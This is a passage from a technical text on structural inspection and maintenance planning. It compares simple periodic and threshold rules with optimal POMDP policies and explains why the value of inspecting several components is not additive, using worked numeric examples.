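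The weak 0.6/0.4 test shows the opposite error. At a 0.2 chance of damage, an agent that must repair after the first alarm has an expected cost of 21.2, compared with 20 if it never tests. The best rule of this kind is therefore never to test, so the calculated value of testing is zero. But an agent that may repeat the test at 0.4 a time can gain 3.3, as we saw earlier. If the rule also forces the agent to inspect, the calculated value can be negative.

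Solving the no-inspection problem exactly makes $\delta_0$ zero, so the result is a lower bound on the true value, as it was for simulated policies.

### How much simple rules cost for one component

Morato and colleagues compared tuned rules with POMDP policies for a steel component with a growing fatigue crack. The component has a planned life of 30 years and fails if the crack grows through its 20 mm thickness. An inspection detects an 8 mm crack with probability 0.63 and a 1 mm crack with probability 0.12.

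They tried two models of the deterioration. One combines the crack size with an unknown growth parameter that stays constant over the component's life. The other combines the crack size with the number of years of deterioration since the component was new or last repaired. With only 930 states, the second model matched a large simulation more closely than the first did with 16,000, so they used it for most of the comparison. Adding the calendar year, to give the problem a fixed end date, raised the number of states to 14,880.

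The table shows the expected costs for two sets of prices, with the rules' costs estimated by simulation:

| Policy | Inspection 5, repair 100, failure 10,000 | Inspection 1, repair 50, failure 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| POMDP policy | 58.35 | 12.45 |
| Periodic, repair after one detection | 69.02 | 16.28 |
| Threshold, repair after one detection | 64.81 | 16.43 |
| Periodic, repair after two detections in a row | – | 14.17 |
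| Threshold, repair after two detections in a row | – | 13.29 |

The best intervals for the one-detection rules were 4 years at the first set of prices and 11 years at the second. These rules cost 11% to 32% more than the POMDP policy. Morato and colleagues also report a gap of 37%, but it comes from a simplified calculation that treats a repaired component as if the inspection had found nothing. They call these percentages cost reductions, although the percentages measure the rules' extra cost. An extra cost of 37% is equivalent to a reduction of 27%.

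Most of the gap at the second set of prices comes from the repair rule, not from the timing of inspections. A repair costs 50 times as much as an inspection, so after one detection it can be worth inspecting again before repairing. Morato and colleagues noticed the POMDP policy doing this in simulated histories and wrote the two-detection rules to copy it. Switching to the two-detection version of the threshold rule removed about four fifths of its gap.

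We can also work out what the restriction does to the value of information. In a third test, with prices of 1, 10 and 100, every method tuned for the 30-year life found that it was best never to inspect or repair, at a cost of 2.25. Without repairs, the expected cost is proportional to the failure cost, so it would be 22.5 at the second set of prices. The POMDP policy saves 10.05 of this, the one-detection periodic rule 6.2 and the two-detection threshold rule 9.2. A rule that costs 31% too much therefore understates the value of having inspections by 38%. (Repairing on a fixed date without inspecting would not help here, because it costs more than it saves.)

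At the first set of prices, subtracting a rule's cost from 225, the cost of never repairing, would overstate the value of inspections. An owner who couldn't inspect would do better to repair on fixed dates, since a repair in year 15 costs 46 after discounting and prevents considerably more than that in expected failure costs.

Morato and colleagues then added a minor repair costing 10 and a more detailed inspection costing 2, which gives one of five results. The POMDP policy cost 12.26, and the best simple rule they tested cost 13.66, or 11% more. Under that rule, the agent inspected when the annual failure probability reached 0.001 and repaired when the expected crack size was above 4 mm. Three possible responses to each of five results already make 243 repair rules, and Morato and colleagues tested only some of them, so a better simple rule may exist.

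Tuning a rule did not save computing time either. The SARSOP solver took less than a second in the simpler problem and a few seconds in the detailed one to find a cheaper policy than any of the rules. These results are for a single component, though, and Morato and colleagues expect such solvers to have difficulty with systems of many components, where a tuned rule is still practical.

### When a simple rule is optimal

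Bismut and Straub cite 2015 work by Nielsen and Sørensen, who found that, for a single component, simple rules cost almost as little as the optimal POMDP policy. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Morato and colleagues' results, since a small change to the repair rule reduced the gap they found from 32% to 7%. For some problems, a simple rule is provably optimal.

The clearest case is the two-state machine with perfect inspections, perfect repairs, no free signals and no end date. Repairing without inspecting costs the same at every belief, and the expected cost of a perfect inspection is a straight line in the chance of damage. The value function is concave and never rises above either line, so it can touch each one only along a single unbroken stretch. The beliefs at which the agent should repair therefore form a single interval, as do the beliefs at which it should inspect. Running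 the machine is best at the remaining beliefs, which may lie on both sides of the inspection interval.

A periodic rule is optimal here too. After every inspection the agent knows the machine is sound, because it either found no damage or repaired the damage it found. Its belief that the machine is damaged then rises along the same path each time, so it should always wait the same number of periods before inspecting again.

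A fixed threshold rule can be suboptimal when the end date is fixed. For the two-period machine, for example, the best plan is to inspect at a belief of 0.2 in period one but not at the same belief in period two. No fixed threshold gives this plan. Under the best fixed threshold, the agent inspects in both periods, at a cost of 18.0 instead of 17.0. The optimal plan in this example can be written as a periodic rule: inspect every two periods, starting with the first.

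Periodic rules do worse when the best time for the next inspection depends on the last result. Fauriat and Zio (2020), in *Optimization of an aperiodic sequential inspection and condition-based maintenance policy*, study a connecting rod that wears gradually and lasts about 200 hours on average. Replacing it costs 50 before failure and 300 after. They choose the time of each inspection by its net value, calculated as if no inspection would follow. The best time for the first inspection is after about 97 hours, and the best time for the next depends on the wear found.

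Fauriat and Zio compared their method with a tuned periodic rule on 500 simulated histories. The periodic rule was substantially more expensive when an inspection cost 5, but the difference nearly disappeared at 0.2, because an unnecessary inspection then wastes little. Their method looks only one inspection ahead, so the comparison does not show how far either policy is from the optimum.

With more than two damage levels, a threshold rule requires a way to rank beliefs from better to worse. Zhang and colleagues use the monotone likelihood ratio order, in which one belief is worse than another if the ratio of its probability to the other's never falls as the damage level rises. Some pairs of beliefs cannot be ranked this way. For the motor-and-gear system described earlier, they assume that worn parts tend to wear further, that a worse motor wears the gear faster, and that a more worn gear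 tends to give stronger signals.

Under precise versions of these assumptions, they prove that if replacing both parts is optimal, it remains optimal when the motor is in worse condition or the agent is more sure that the gear is worn. The worse the motor is, the less sure the agent has to be that the gear is worn before replacing both. But there need not be a threshold between doing nothing and replacing only the motor, because the expected cost of both choices rises as the agent becomes more sure that the gear is worn.

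Zhang and colleagues then compared simpler replacement rules with the optimal policy in 64 cases. A fixed threshold for the gear, with the best decisions for the motor, cost 1.9% more on average and 3.7% more at most. Fixed thresholds for both parts cost 3.3% more on average and 5.7% more at most. A policy that ignored the motor's effect on the gear seems to have cost only about 0.6% more on average. Zhang and colleagues report 2.39% for this average, but that does not match their breakdown of the cases, where the figures for two rules also seem to be swapped in two rows.

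These gaps are much smaller than those for the fatigue crack. However, the signals about the gear are free and the agent never decides whether to buy an inspection, so the results support simple rules for replacement more than for inspection.

### Ranking components by their separate values

An owner of many components also has to decide which ones to inspect. According to Bismut and Straub, Luque and Straub found that optimising each component separately can give plans that are far from optimal for the whole structure. Bismut and Straub's rule has one setting for how many components to inspect in each campaign and another for how to rank them. The ranking uses a simple index in place of the value of information, which is hard to compute for a large system.

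Memarzadeh and Pozzi (2015), in *System-level Inspection Scheduling*, simplify the calculation of the value of information by assuming that later inspections will be allocated at random, independently for each component and each period. Each component then becomes a separate POMDP, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of components. The owner calculates the value of inspecting each component now and gives priority to those with the highest values.

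Suppose an owner has ten copies of the two-period machine and can inspect two of them in each period. If the owner chose machines at random in period two, each would have a 0.2 chance of a free inspection then. Inspecting a machine in period one would be worth 8.1, between the value of 8.4 if no later inspection is possible and 6.8 if one is certain. Values calculated this way are approximate, because the owner would actually pick the machines most in need of inspection. In their 2016 paper, Memarzadeh and Pozzi also recommended ranking components by their separate values as an effective heuristic for scheduling inspections across a system.

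Lin, Song and Pozzi (2021), in *Optimal Inspection of Network Systems via Value of Information Analysis*, instead calculate what inspecting one component is worth to the whole system. They find simple rules for the case where the owner can act only on the system as a whole and all inspections are equally accurate. If any single failure stops the system, the owner should inspect the least reliable component. If the system works as long as one component does, the owner should inspect the most reliable one. In either system, inspecting the recommended component can both raise and lower the system's failure probability the most, so it is worth at least as much as inspecting any other, whatever the costs. The rules hold even if the components' conditions are correlated.

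The ranking for a system that fails when any component fails can change if the owner can repair components individually. Suppose a system failure costs 100, each repair costs 30, and two components are damaged independently with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2. Without inspections, the owner should repair only the first, at an expected total cost of 50. A perfect inspection of the first component is worth 9 because it sometimes avoids a needless repair. The owner should instead inspect the second, although it is more reliable, because that inspection sometimes prevents a failure and is worth 14.

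Calculating these values for a general network of 20 components takes about 22 trillion steps by Lin and colleagues' formula, compared with 21 million if the owner can act only on the whole system. Lin and colleagues propose a shortcut in which a result can change the plan only for the component inspected. The shortcut never overstates the value of an inspection, but it can rank components wrongly. In a network of six components, it ranked the wrong component first because a result for one component should have changed the repair plan for others.

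### Why separate values do not add up

Even if the value of each inspection is calculated exactly when considered separately, the owner cannot add these values to find the value of a set of inspections. Suppose two components each have a 0.2 chance of damage, and damage to either stops the system, at a cost of 100. The owner can repair each component separately, and inspections are perfect.

With a repair cost of 30 and independent damage, the owner should repair neither component without an inspection. The chance of a stoppage is then $1-0.8^2=0.36$, so the expected cost is 36. Inspecting one component lowers the cost to 26, because the owner can repair that component if it is damaged but still faces an expected cost of 20 from the other. Inspecting both lowers the cost to 12, the expected cost of repairing whatever is damaged. Inspecting one component is therefore worth 10, and inspecting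 both is worth 24.

The table compares this case with two others:

| Case | Value of one inspection | Sum of the two separate values | Value of both together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent damage, repair costs 30 | 10 | 20 | 24 |
| Independent damage, repair costs 80 | 0 | 0 | 6.4 |
| A shared fault damages both or neither, repair costs 30 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

When damage is independent, inspecting both components is worth more than the sum of the values of inspecting each alone, because a repair is useful only if the other component is sound. If a repair costs 80, an owner who inspects one component and finds damage gains nothing by repairing it, since the repair and the remaining risk from the other component together cost 100, the same as letting the system stop. An owner who also knows that the other component is sound can repair for 80 and avoid the stoppage. With a shared fault, the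 second inspection gives the same result as the first, so inspecting both is worth no more than inspecting one.

Valuing each component as if it were the whole system causes a different error. With a repair cost of 30, each inspection would seem to be worth 14 and the pair 28. This is more than the true 24 because it counts the cost of a stoppage twice when both components are damaged.

As with the weak test, an owner who judges the inspections one at a time can miss a worthwhile purchase. In the case where the repair costs 80, that owner would buy neither inspection at 3 each, although the pair is worth more than the 6 it costs.
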